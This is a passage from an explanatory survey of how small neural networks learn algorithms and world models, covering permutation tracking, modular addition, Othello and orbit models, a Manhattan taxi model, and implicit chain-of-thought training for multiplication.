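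The GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two types. Pythia models tended towards the associative type when trained from pretrained weights and towards the parity-associative type when trained from random weights. Model size made little difference.

Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation, largely because Pythia-160M has only 12 layers and could not apply 100 permutations at one per layer. It is more informative that they did not find the fully parallel algorithm on S3, since the number of layers that algorithm needs does not grow with the length of the sequence.

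Both types were nearly perfect on sequences up to about the training length, although the associative models learned faster and ended with a somewhat lower loss. On longer sequences, accuracy fell steeply in both, but usually at greater lengths in the associative models. The parity-associative models still got the parity right at lengths where they got the full state wrong, so the procedure for the remaining information failed first.

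### Why labels at every position did not settle the matter

These models had far more guidance than a single final answer. Their loss was

L = −Σ log p(sₜ | a₀, …, aₜ), summed over t = 0 to 99,

where aₜ is a permutation and sₜ is the correct state after it. Each sequence therefore came with 100 labels, and each label was exactly the value that a step-by-step algorithm would carry forward to the next position. The models still learned two different algorithms, and neither carries that value forward.

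The structure of a transformer helps explain this. The top layer predicts each state, but the next position can read only from lower layers. The models also did not receive their earlier predictions as input, unlike a model that writes out its steps. The labels therefore specified each position's output but did not make the previous state available for computing the next one.

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, trained different architectures on the same kind of labels. In their main task, the models added a sequence of numbers modulo m (keeping only the remainder after division by m), and the label at every position was the running sum. For sums modulo 5 and lengths from 2 to 20, a transformer needed about two million training sequences, while a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates a single hidden state,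 needed 80.

They then tested whether a network reuses one procedure for all lengths. Let Nₙ be the number of examples needed to learn length n alone, and N_joint the number needed to learn all lengths together. The sharing factor is

κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint,

where L is the greatest length. If an addition step learned at one length also works at the others, joint training should be cheaper and κ should be well above 1. With labels at every position it was far above 1 for recurrent networks, but about 1 or lower for transformers. The networks with a high κ were also the ones that worked on sequences longer than any in training. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that transformers learn largely separate solutions for each length. This evidence is indirect, because κ measures how much data a network needs and not what it computes inside.

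### Steering a model towards one algorithm

Both algorithms arose without special treatment, so Li and colleagues tested whether extra training would favour one of them. They first trained models to predict only the parity of the state, then trained them on the full S3 task. GPT-2 and Pythia models that started from random weights learned the parity-associative algorithm. Pretrained Pythia models provided a stronger test because they normally favoured the associative algorithm. Training on parity first consistently switched them to the parity-associative one.

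Adding a prediction head to an early layer, such as the third, had the same effect. One version trained the head to predict only the parity, and the other added the current permutation to the target so that the layer would keep that too. Both reliably produced parity-associative models, but the second usually did better on longer sequences.

Another kind of preliminary training had the opposite effect without using any intermediate quantity. Li and colleagues generated documents in which the six permutations of S3 served as words. Each document mixed four topics, and each topic made some words more common than others. Models that first learned to predict the next word in these documents always went on to learn the associative algorithm, and a second set of topics gave the same result. Preliminary training on uniformly random permutations did not change the proportions of the two types, so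 extra training on the same vocabulary was not enough. Li and colleagues did not establish why topics favour the associative algorithm.

They also expected that starting with short sequences would help, because parity might be a less useful shortcut on them. They trained GPT-2 on the first 10 permutations, then 25, 50 and 100. Two of five runs became associative and three parity-associative, about the usual split. All five were perfect on 25 permutations. The two types differed only when training moved to 50, because the associative models could already handle the longer sequences and the others had to learn them.

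In the permutation task, training on parity selected the algorithm that usually generalises less well to longer sequences. Parity is correct for every sequence and the final state determines it, so a sensible designer could easily choose it as a target. But it supplies only part of the answer early and leaves the harder part to a less reliable procedure. The partial parities that Kim and Suzuki supplied for strings of bits were different, because each was used to compute the next and the network could not otherwise find the solution. Correctness is therefore a poor guide to whether an intermediate quantity makes a good target. It also matters which algorithms use the quantity and how well the rest of each algorithm generalises.

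For most of the steering experiments, Li and colleagues classified models by their accuracy at different lengths after 10,000 training steps, without repeating the full set of internal tests. This classification relies on the link they had found in earlier runs between these accuracy patterns and the internal signatures.

### The clock and the pizza

The permutation models give different answers when the sequences are long enough. Addition modulo 59 has only 3,481 possible inputs, and a network can get all of them right, so networks that do can differ only internally. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argued that small networks solve this task by at least two algorithms, but later work has revised that conclusion.

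Addition on a clock face, which is modulo 12, illustrates both algorithms. The networks represent numbers as points around a circle. The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two points. For example, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, so the sum is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. To add the angles, a network has to multiply coordinates of one point by coordinates of the other.

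The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points instead. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. Both midpoints are on the same line through the centre, and both pairs add up to 4 on the clock. Each sum has its own line, so the network can identify the sum from the pair of opposite "slices" that the midpoint falls in. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are different. Networks get around this by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

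For one circle, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between consecutive numbers. Under the pizza algorithm, the score of the right answer depends on the distance between a and b. Zhong and colleagues examined a transformer with attention weights fixed to be equal. When they isolated one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the transformer's outputs, and the clock formula explained about 75%. In a standard transformer, the score of the right answer depended much less on the distance between a and b. When they varied the strength of learned attention, the networks switched sharply from one pattern to the other. Every run in this comparison reached 100% validation accuracy.

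In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) described the clock and the pizza as versions of a single algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets you identify a whole number from 0 to 90 by its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. For example, only 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each group of neurons in a network similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the candidate that appears in every group's set. At this level of description, the clock and the pizza differ only in how they carry out these steps.

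Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, challenged the evidence that networks learn the clock algorithm. After the attention step, a clock network should arrange its inputs on a circle, and a pizza network should spread them over a disc. They found discs in both kinds of transformer, including the original clock network published by Zhong and colleagues. In each kind, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the group of neurons they examined. They concluded from this and a comparison of hundreds of trained networks that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

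Zhong and colleagues measured how symmetrically the two inputs affect the output. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that this measure misclassifies some networks, but its typical values still differ clearly between the two kinds of transformer. They also trained a plain network that receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together, and its first layer formed a torus, the surface of a ring. They count all these networks as one family because a disc is a flattened version of that torus. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, still describes the clock and the pizza as separate algorithms.

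The number of algorithms therefore depends on how detailed the description is, as with the circuits for XOR. The evidence shows that networks with perfect accuracy can have different first-layer representations, depending on their architecture, but it no longer supports a clean split between the clock and pizza algorithms.

### Walkers on a grid

Architecture has a similar effect on models that predict a sequence. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) uses a random walker that starts at the centre of a grid and takes 20 steps, each left, right, up or down. The walker has to finish at a set endpoint, and all paths that do so are equally likely. The network receives only the moves so far and predicts the next one.

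The walker's position and the time are enough to calculate the exact probability of each possible next move. Suppose the walker must return to the centre and, after six moves, is two squares to the right of it with 14 moves remaining. The probability that it next moves left is about 33%, right 18%, and up or down 24% each. The researchers could therefore compute the lowest loss any predictor can achieve, and they checked the networks on every possible sequence of moves, weighting each sequence by its probability.

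Transformers reached this optimum with a two-stage computation. The first attention layer gave almost equal weight to all earlier moves. Each move contributed a direction, with left opposite right and up opposite down, so their average was the walker's displacement divided by the number of moves. Combined with a signal for the time, this average gives the walker's position on a map. The later layers turned that position into probabilities for the next move. Transformers trained with one endpoint, with two possible endpoints, or with obstacles on the grid formed very similar maps in the first stage and differed mainly in the second.

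The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks, which reached the same optimal loss, apart from a small gap for some of the smallest networks on the grid with obstacles. Probes could also read the position and time from the networks' hidden states, so an ordinary probing study might have concluded that both architectures had learned the same thing.

The difference appeared in a probe that predicted the activations from position and time, rather than the reverse. In the transformers, position and time explained 86 to 99% of the variation just after attention, so the state of the world was isolated as a separate stage. The recurrent networks had no such stage. Position and time explained 48 to 79% of the variation in their hidden states, which mixed these quantities with other information.

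The grid with obstacles shows that the transformers' map contains more than the next prediction requires. At three of its positions, obstacles block the squares to the left and right, and the walker is equally likely to go up or down. The transformers could treat these positions alike without increasing their loss, but their first stage represented them differently. A recurrent network is less able to merge them, because its hidden state is its only record of the past and the three positions lead to different futures. This difference in storage requirements may also explain part of the contrast between the architectures, since a recurrent network has no layer that corresponds exactly to the stage after attention.

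The loss therefore did not determine whether a network had a separate map. The experiment does not show whether a separate map is an advantage, because the researchers did not test the networks on altered grids or longer walks.

### From small models to larger ones

Small tasks are well suited to disproving general claims, since one counterexample is enough. The permutation models show that correct labels at every position do not guarantee a particular algorithm. Researchers can also repeat training hundreds of times and, on some tasks, check every input.

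A list of known algorithms may leave out what many networks do. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to full accuracy arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or in more complicated curves, and the study left their algorithms largely unexplained. The signatures in the permutation study have a related weakness. Li and colleagues stress that a model using an algorithm must show its signatures, but that showing them does not prove the model uses that algorithm. Runs also differed within a single type: parity-associative models on S3 grouped the six states into three pairs, each with one odd and one even state, but different runs formed different pairs.

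The proportions also do not carry over to other models. Pretraining alone changed which algorithm Pythia usually learned, so the even split among GPT-2 models is weak evidence about a larger model with different training. The parity shortcut is specific to permutations, and Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use either algorithm to follow a situation described in ordinary text.

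## Accurate predictors tested for the structure behind their data

Some training data come from a process that researchers know exactly, such as gravity, a street map or the rules of a board game. A model that predicts such data well may have a world model, an internal representation of the states and rules that generate the data, or it may predict well in some other way. Researchers have no short list of candidate algorithms for these models, as they do for permutations, so they examine how a model learns new tasks, what its activations contain, or what it does in unusual situations. These tests have sometimes led to opposite conclusions, in one case about the same model.

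### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue that how a model generalises from a few examples shows which states it works with. Their test, the inductive bias probe, uses fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model a little further on a new task. This changes the model's weights, whereas an ordinary probe leaves them unchanged.

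The simplest case is a walker on a line with five positions, which they call a lattice. The walker starts at position 1, and each token moves it left, right or not at all. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The test has four steps:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 examples that follow these labels.
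3. Record the copy's predictions for other sequences.
4. Start again with new random labels, 100 times in all.

A model that generalises by position will give "right" and "right, right, left" the same label every time. It will often give different labels to sequences that end in different places. Two measures capture these properties. For sequences x and x′ and a fine-tuned copy m,

R-IB = P[m(x) = m(x′), given that x and x′ lead to the same state],

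D-IB = 1 − P[m(x) = m(x′), given that x and x′ lead to different states].

R-IB measures a model's inductive bias towards respecting state, and D-IB measures its bias towards distinguishing state. A model that labels everything 0 gets a perfect R-IB score, so the test needs both. Because two different states share a random label half the time, Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

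They also applied the test to Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs it traps between two of the player's own. The models were given only the list of moves. The table compares models that first learned to predict the next token to networks of the same design that started from random weights. An LSTM is a type of recurrent network.

| Model | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
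|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random weights | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, random weights | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Both pretrained models chose legal moves more than 99% of the time, but pretraining on Othello left the transformer's R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB. On the lattice, the transformer did worse than the recurrent networks, which is consistent with Ebrahimi and colleagues' evidence that transformers share less between sequences of different lengths.

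Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models group states by their legal next moves. On the lattice, positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same three moves, so a model can treat them alike when it predicts which moves are legal. The Othello scores support this explanation. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves, and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. They also fine-tuned models to output the whole board. The predicted board was often wrong but still had the same legal moves as the true one.

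### What a low score leaves open

A low score on this test does not show that the board is missing from the model. Pretraining helped the transformer a great deal on more natural tasks that depend only on the board. For example, its accuracy at telling which player had more discs was 75% from random weights and 96% after pretraining. One possible reason for the contrast is that random board labels are unusually hard to learn, since changing a single disc can change the label. A model that represents the board square by square could easily learn to compare disc counts and still do badly on random labels. Models that did better on the test also tended to do better on the natural tasks, so the scores do give some information about transfer.

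Ordinary probes give a more favourable picture of Othello models. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined Othello-GPT, a transformer from earlier work that predicts a legal move 99.94% of the time. A linear probe classified each square as "mine", "theirs" or "empty" with 99% accuracy. The list of moves is enough to fill in much of the board without working out the flips, so the study used a board with no flips as its baseline. The probe still closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and perfect accuracy.

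The model also uses this information. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which changing the activations along the probe's directions changed the model's moves. But Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, note that Othello-GPT also relies on various brittle heuristics. Its world model explains only part of its behaviour, which is consistent with both the successful probes and the poor generalisation.

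### Orbits without a law of gravity

Kepler could predict planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Newton's law of gravitation explained those shapes and also applied to other problems. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer would make the same advance. They trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict planets' next positions from their past ones, using 10 million simulated sequences that each described a solar system with up to ten planets.

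The model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems outside its training data, where 1 means an exact fit. Its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the last position.

In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies make up the state, which determines all later positions. These quantities vary continuously, so the test cannot simply classify inputs as having the same state or different states. Vafa and colleagues compared the model with an oracle, a simple predictor that receives the true state. They fine-tuned the model on 100 small tasks whose outputs were linear functions of the state, then checked whether it gave similar outputs wherever the oracle did. The model often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar states.

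They then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on a planet. The correct answer is

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The model received 1% of the true forces for the planets of our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger experiment with about 10,000 solar systems, Vafa and colleagues applied symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the predicted strength of the force. Five random samples of the predictions produced five different formulas. One was

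F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)),

which does not depend on distance at all. When an oracle with access to the true state made the predictions, the same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

Symbolic regression always returns a formula, so these formulas shouldn't be read as the model's own theory of gravity. A formula full of nested cosines mainly shows that no simple law fitted the predictions. The variation between samples is stronger evidence against a single law, because if the model had applied one throughout, the search should have found similar formulas each time. Training on a simpler set of two-body systems did not help. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had pieced together heuristics for particular tasks.

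### Does fine-tuning damage what it measures?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning can erase the knowledge the test is meant to detect. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared two ways of extracting forces from the model. With the weights frozen, a linear probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true forces on 50 test sets outside the training range. After they fine-tuned the whole model, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network had done part of the computation. Symbolic regression on the frozen probe's output found a term in 1/r² and an extra term that is not in Newton's law.

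They attribute the damage to narrow fine-tuning data. In the dataset they reproduced, every star had the same mass. Fine-tuning weakened the representation of speed and distance but left the representation of mass intact. This plausibly explains the experiment on our own solar system, which has only one star, but not the larger experiment, in which Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass and still got implausible formulas.

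Testing a model by fine-tuning it can also overstate what it had already learned. Internò and colleagues trained networks on simulated supernova explosions, and none predicted the explosions well. Probes on the frozen networks could not recover the gas's internal energy. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, but the network had probably learned the energy only then.

The two groups measure different things. A frozen probe detects information about forces, while the inductive bias probe tests whether the model uses that information when it learns something new, as a scientist adapting it to another problem would want. The activations can contain approximate forces that have little effect on the result of fine-tuning.

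### Coordinates, noise and context length

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated whether the orbit model's design caused the failure. They partly reversed the result by changing the design, without training any model on forces. They used force values only afterwards, to train probes.

The first problem was the way the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. Each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, starts out random. Neighbouring bins therefore start out no more alike than distant ones, and the model has to learn from data which bins are close together. The released model had only partly learned this. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read each bin's coordinate from its embedding, R² was about 0.86. On the resulting map,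 a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. Gravity depends on distance, so a model can hardly compute it accurately from a map like this, although the embeddings could encode positions more accurately in some non-linear form that the probe missed.

In small experiments with points moving along a sine wave, the error of the learned map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins multiplied the error by about 2.5, and doubling the data divided it by about 2.2. In larger experiments, extra data brought diminishing returns, while using fewer bins still helped a lot. But coarse bins limit how precisely a model can state a position.

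Continuous coordinates avoid the problem, since nearby positions have similar values. Vafa and colleagues had tried them and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to error accumulation. The model generates an orbit by repeatedly taking its own predictions as input, so small errors can grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. To counter this, they added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to predict the right next position from slightly wrong inputs. With a well-chosen noise level, continuous coordinates beat bins at every dataset size they tried.

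These two changes produced a better predictor, but it still did not represent forces precisely. The remaining factor was how much of the past the model could see. Under Newton's laws, two recent positions are enough for a good prediction over a short time step Δt:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − Δt² · GM · r(t)/|r(t)|³.

Here r is the planet's position relative to the sun and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term is the sun's pull. Kepler's approach fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along the curve, without using force. Liu and colleagues trained models with different context lengths (the number of past positions available) and used linear probes to look for the quantities each approach uses.

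| Past positions available | R² for forces | R² for the parameters of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They call the short-context model Newtonian and the long-context model Keplerian. The Keplerian model made smaller errors when it generated orbits. Fitting an ellipse to many noisy points averages out much of the noise that would remain in a force computed from only two.

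On perfectly clean orbits, fitting an ellipse and computing forces could predict equally well, and the loss would not distinguish them. With noisy inputs, the loss can favour the ellipse, which goes beyond ordinary underspecification. A designer who wants the model to compute forces would then be working against the main training target, and could not count on more data or longer training to produce that computation. Limiting the context solved this by removing the long history that gave the ellipse its advantage, but it also reduced accuracy somewhat.

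The new setup was much easier, so the reversal is only partial. Liu and colleagues simulated one planet around a fixed sun, with a constant time step and GM. The force per unit of planetary mass then depends only on the planet's current position. In the original data, a model also had to work out the star's mass from the motion. The evidence for both kinds of model comes only from linear probes, which do not show whether the predictions depend on the forces or the ellipse. The researchers also chose two past positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs no more.

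### A taxi model with an incoherent map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the model learned to predict the next direction. The true street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some models learned from shortest paths on this map, some from shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and some from random walks.

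Nearly every turn that the models predicted was legal, but this is weak evidence that they had learned a map. The study illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows. Players may drop a disc into any column that is not full, so a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

Better tests have to examine longer continuations. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are valid after both. The compression score measures how often the model's predictions reflect this. If two routes lead to different states, some continuation is valid after only one of them, and distinction recall measures how many such continuations the model identifies. The researchers also replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones to simulate detours,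 and counted how often the model still produced a valid route.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest paths, altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

Even the random-walk model passed only half of the compression tests. It produced valid routes in 51% of cases when Vafa and colleagues forced detours at 75% of turns, each time choosing the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability. The street map they reconstructed from its routes contained impossible streets, including long flyovers across other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate and drew a map from those, which was much closer to the real Manhattan. They concluded that the model's map was incoherent, rather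 than correct with occasional errors.

### A faithful map inside the same model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk model and reached a different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average to get a direction representing that intersection. They then located the taxi by comparing new activations with these averages. For 99.6% of intersections, this readout was right at least 90% of the time.

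They then tested whether the model uses these directions. For a taxi at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the model's activations and added the direction of another intersection, one move from the destination. If the model uses the directions, it should output the turn that leads from the new intersection to the destination. It did so in more than half of the trials for 94% of the intersections they could test.

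The model also represented the streets. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's direction and gave the model a move, the direction for the correct next intersection grew most for 77% of streets. They also found a separate signal for which way the destination lay. Removing this signal left nearly all moves legal, but on long trips the model reached its destination 23% of the time, down from 94%.

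They explain the illegal turns as errors in locating the taxi on this map. The model represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in a small part of its activation space, so many of these directions overlap. The signal for the true position is normally strong enough to dominate, but it becomes much weaker when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. The directions for other intersections then interfere, and the model may choose a turn that is legal at one of those intersections instead. These situations make up about 0.1% of ordinary rides but 5.4% of the test rides, where they account for 57% of the illegal moves.

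The overlap does limited harm because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. When the model confuses two of them, the next turn is often still legal. The lattice and Othello experiments showed a similar grouping by legal moves, but the taxi model also has a detailed map.

To test their explanation, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true position after every move. The share of test rides without illegal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success with detours from 63% to 72%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Many failures remained on the last two measures, so weak position signals may be only part of the explanation. The edit also needs the true position from outside the model, so it can help diagnose the failures but can't repair the model in ordinary use.

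They also reinterpret the compression score. In 146 pairs of routes, the activations identified the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes every time, even though 94 of the pairs failed the test. The failures arose later, during the long continuations that the test uses. The score was 0.98 for destinations at most four moves away and 0.17 for destinations more than 60 moves away.

### How both taxi studies can be right

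The 2024 study counts a map as recovered if the model accepts exactly the routes that the map allows. The random-walk model fails by this standard, and Beckmann and colleagues observe the same failures. Their own claim is about the model's activations, which encode the intersections and streets and influence its turns. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also define a world model by a network's internals. In their example, a program that predicts every tic-tac-toe board from a lookup table would behave perfectly, but they see little use in saying that it has a model of the game.

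The studies conflict over the cause of the failures. The incoherent map that Vafa and colleagues drew accurately records the model's routes, but an incoherent internal map is not the only possible cause. Their control ruled out errors that occur at random along a route, but not localisation errors, which cluster in rare situations and depend on which intersections the model confuses. The interventions inside the model are therefore better evidence about the cause, although the behavioural result matters more to someone who needs directions around road closures.

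The two studies agree about the models trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues' readout reached 90% accuracy for only 13% and 17% of intersections in the two models of this kind. The original study reported probe accuracy above 90% for these models, but that figure is an average over examples, not a count of well-represented intersections. Both studies found that random walks gave much better results than shortest paths. Vafa and colleagues saw a similar contrast in Othello, where a model trained on synthetic games did well on their tests and one trained on championship games did poorly. The training target was the next move in every case, but varied data made it more informative, probably because random moves reach many situations that efficient routes and expert games avoid.

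### Good performance with a poor internal model

By contrast, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, found that agents trained on rewards often performed well even though their predictions of their own internal states were inaccurate after only a few steps. The agents controlled simple simulated machines, such as a pendulum or a pole balanced on a cart, and had a component that learned to predict how their internal state would change after each action. The researchers ran this component forward for many steps without new observations, then compared its predictions with the internal states that the agent computed from the actual observations.

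Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider studied how this happens in one such agent, TD-MPC2. They removed the parts trained on rewards and chose actions by planning with the predictive component alone. Versions with accurate predictions performed as well as before, but versions that had learned the pendulum and cart tasks from images predicted poorly and did much worse. In those versions, the parts trained on rewards had been compensating for an inaccurate model of the machine.

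## Steps shown in training and then removed

A designer who knows the intermediate steps of a task can train a model on them even if the finished model must answer without writing them down. Implicit chain of thought, a method from Yuntian Deng and colleagues, first trains a model to write out all the steps, then removes them from the training data in stages. By the end, the model receives only the question and outputs only the answer, so any intermediate work must happen in its hidden activations. Small transformers have learned tasks this way that they failed to learn from questions and answers alone.

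### Multiplying two four-digit numbers

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of training a transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers. The transformer had two layers with four attention heads each, the smallest size at which implicit chain of thought worked.

Count the digits of each number from the right, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units. The product then follows column by column:

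- sₖ = the sum of all products aᵢ·bⱼ with i + j = k
- ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁
- cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10
- rₖ = ĉₖ / 10, rounded down

Here sₖ is the sum of the partial products in column k, rₖ is the carry into the next column, and cₖ is the answer's digit in column k. The running sum ĉₖ adds sₖ to the carry from the previous column and determines both cₖ and rₖ. For 12 × 34, the digits are a₁ = 1, a₀ = 2, b₁ = 3 and b₀ = 4.

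| Column k | Partial products | sₖ | Carry in | Running sum ĉₖ | Digit cₖ | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 × 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The digits give 408 when read from the bottom up. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, a middle digit of the result depends on many pairs of digits. For example, c₃ depends on four products in its own column and, through the carries, on six more from earlier columns.

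Trained end to end for 13 passes through 80,800 problems, the network got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole answers, and 60 passes gave the same result. A larger network, with 12 layers and eight heads, got 80% of digits and 1% of answers right. The small network quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later learned c₂. The loss on the other four digits stopped falling, although they were by then the only remaining source of error.

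In implicit chain of thought training, each multiplication problem came with a trace showing the first number multiplied by each digit of the second in turn, with a running total. The trace for 12 × 34 is 48, then 360, then their sum, 408. Bai and colleagues removed eight more tokens from the start of the trace after each pass through the data. The finished network solved all 1,000 test problems without writing any steps.

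The end-to-end network got only about 1% of its training problems right, so it never fitted the task. The steps therefore made it possible for training to find a solution, rather than determining which of several solutions that fit equally well it found. Implicit chain of thought found a solution with the same architecture, so the network was large enough. The last stage of that method used the same inputs and targets as end-to-end training and differed only in its starting weights. End-to-end training does not always fail, but the exception Bai and colleagues cite is earlier work in which a model with two billion parameters reached 95% after fine-tuning.

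### An extra loss on the running sum

The third method never showed the network a trace. Instead, Bai and colleagues attached a small linear output to each of two attention heads in the second layer and trained both outputs to predict the running sum. The loss was

L = L(answer) + λ · L(running sum), with

L(running sum) = ½ Σₕ ⅛ Σₖ (wₕ · uₕₖ − ĉₖ)².

In this formula, uₕₖ is the output of head h at the position where the network predicts digit cₖ, and wₕ is a list of learned weights. The sums cover the two heads and the eight digits of the answer. For 12 × 34, the targets for the first three columns would be 8, 10 and 4.

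With this addition, the two-layer network reached 99%. It again learned the outermost digits first, but then continued inwards and learned c₅ last. The method depends on the designer knowing that ĉₖ is the right quantity to supply, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy is specific to the task.

### The attention tree

Bai and colleagues used attention maps to trace how the implicit chain-of-thought network brings the right digits together. In the first layer, each head reads one digit from each number, and the position where it does so stores the result. When the network predicts an output digit, heads in the second layer retrieve the relevant results from a few of these positions. The researchers call this pattern an attention tree.

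To predict c₂, for instance, the second layer reads the positions of b₂ and c₀, among others. At b₂, one first-layer head has already read a₁ and b₁, and another has read a₀ and b₂. At c₀, the same heads have read a₁ with b₀ and a₀ with b₁. The network begins to collect pairs while it is reading the question. Each head outputs a weighted sum of two vectors, one per digit. This sum identifies the pair but does not multiply the digits, so the multiplication has to happen in the non-linear parts of the network.

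The written steps helped the model learn this mechanism, but the mechanism appears to use a different procedure. The steps multiplied a whole number by one digit, as in 12 × 4 = 48, while the tree gathers pairs of single digits by column.

Two further tests support the comparison with the end-to-end network. Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each output digit. The middle output digits responded properly to the earlier input digits in the successful network but not in the end-to-end network. Linear probes also predicted ĉₖ much more accurately from the successful network. The probe result is informative because implicit chain of thought never used ĉₖ as a target. It would prove little about the network with the extra loss, which was trained to make ĉₖ readable.

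The network with the extra loss formed a similar tree, but it also had a second-layer head that read all the necessary digits at once. Bai and colleagues conclude that the two mechanisms are similar but not necessarily identical. Both networks answer almost every problem correctly, so even after intermediate targets have solved the search problem, accuracy doesn't fully determine the mechanism. Attention maps show only where information could flow, so activation patching on individual branches of the tree would be a stronger test of whether the answers depend on them.

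### Twenty-five steps in one layer

Tsilivis and colleagues studied the same kind of training on automata. Most of their automata add a sequence of numbers modulo n, and one tracks rearrangements of three objects. The network reads 15, 20 or 25 symbols and must give the final state. A full trace lists the state after every symbol.

Four-layer transformers failed to learn these tasks end to end but succeeded when they could write every state. When training gradually removed the states, many runs ended with more than 95% accuracy and no written states, while the others remained near chance. Every batch consisted of newly generated sequences, so a network that failed on new sequences had also failed to fit its training data. As with multiplication, training with the steps first let many networks find a solution that end-to-end training had not found.

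Such a network needed only four layers to solve tasks whose written traces had 25 states, and only one layer for some of the addition tasks, so it could not have been computing just one state per layer. When Tsilivis and colleagues held the number of parameters roughly constant, wide networks with four layers also succeeded more often than narrow ones with ten or 25, even though only the deepest networks had a layer for every step.

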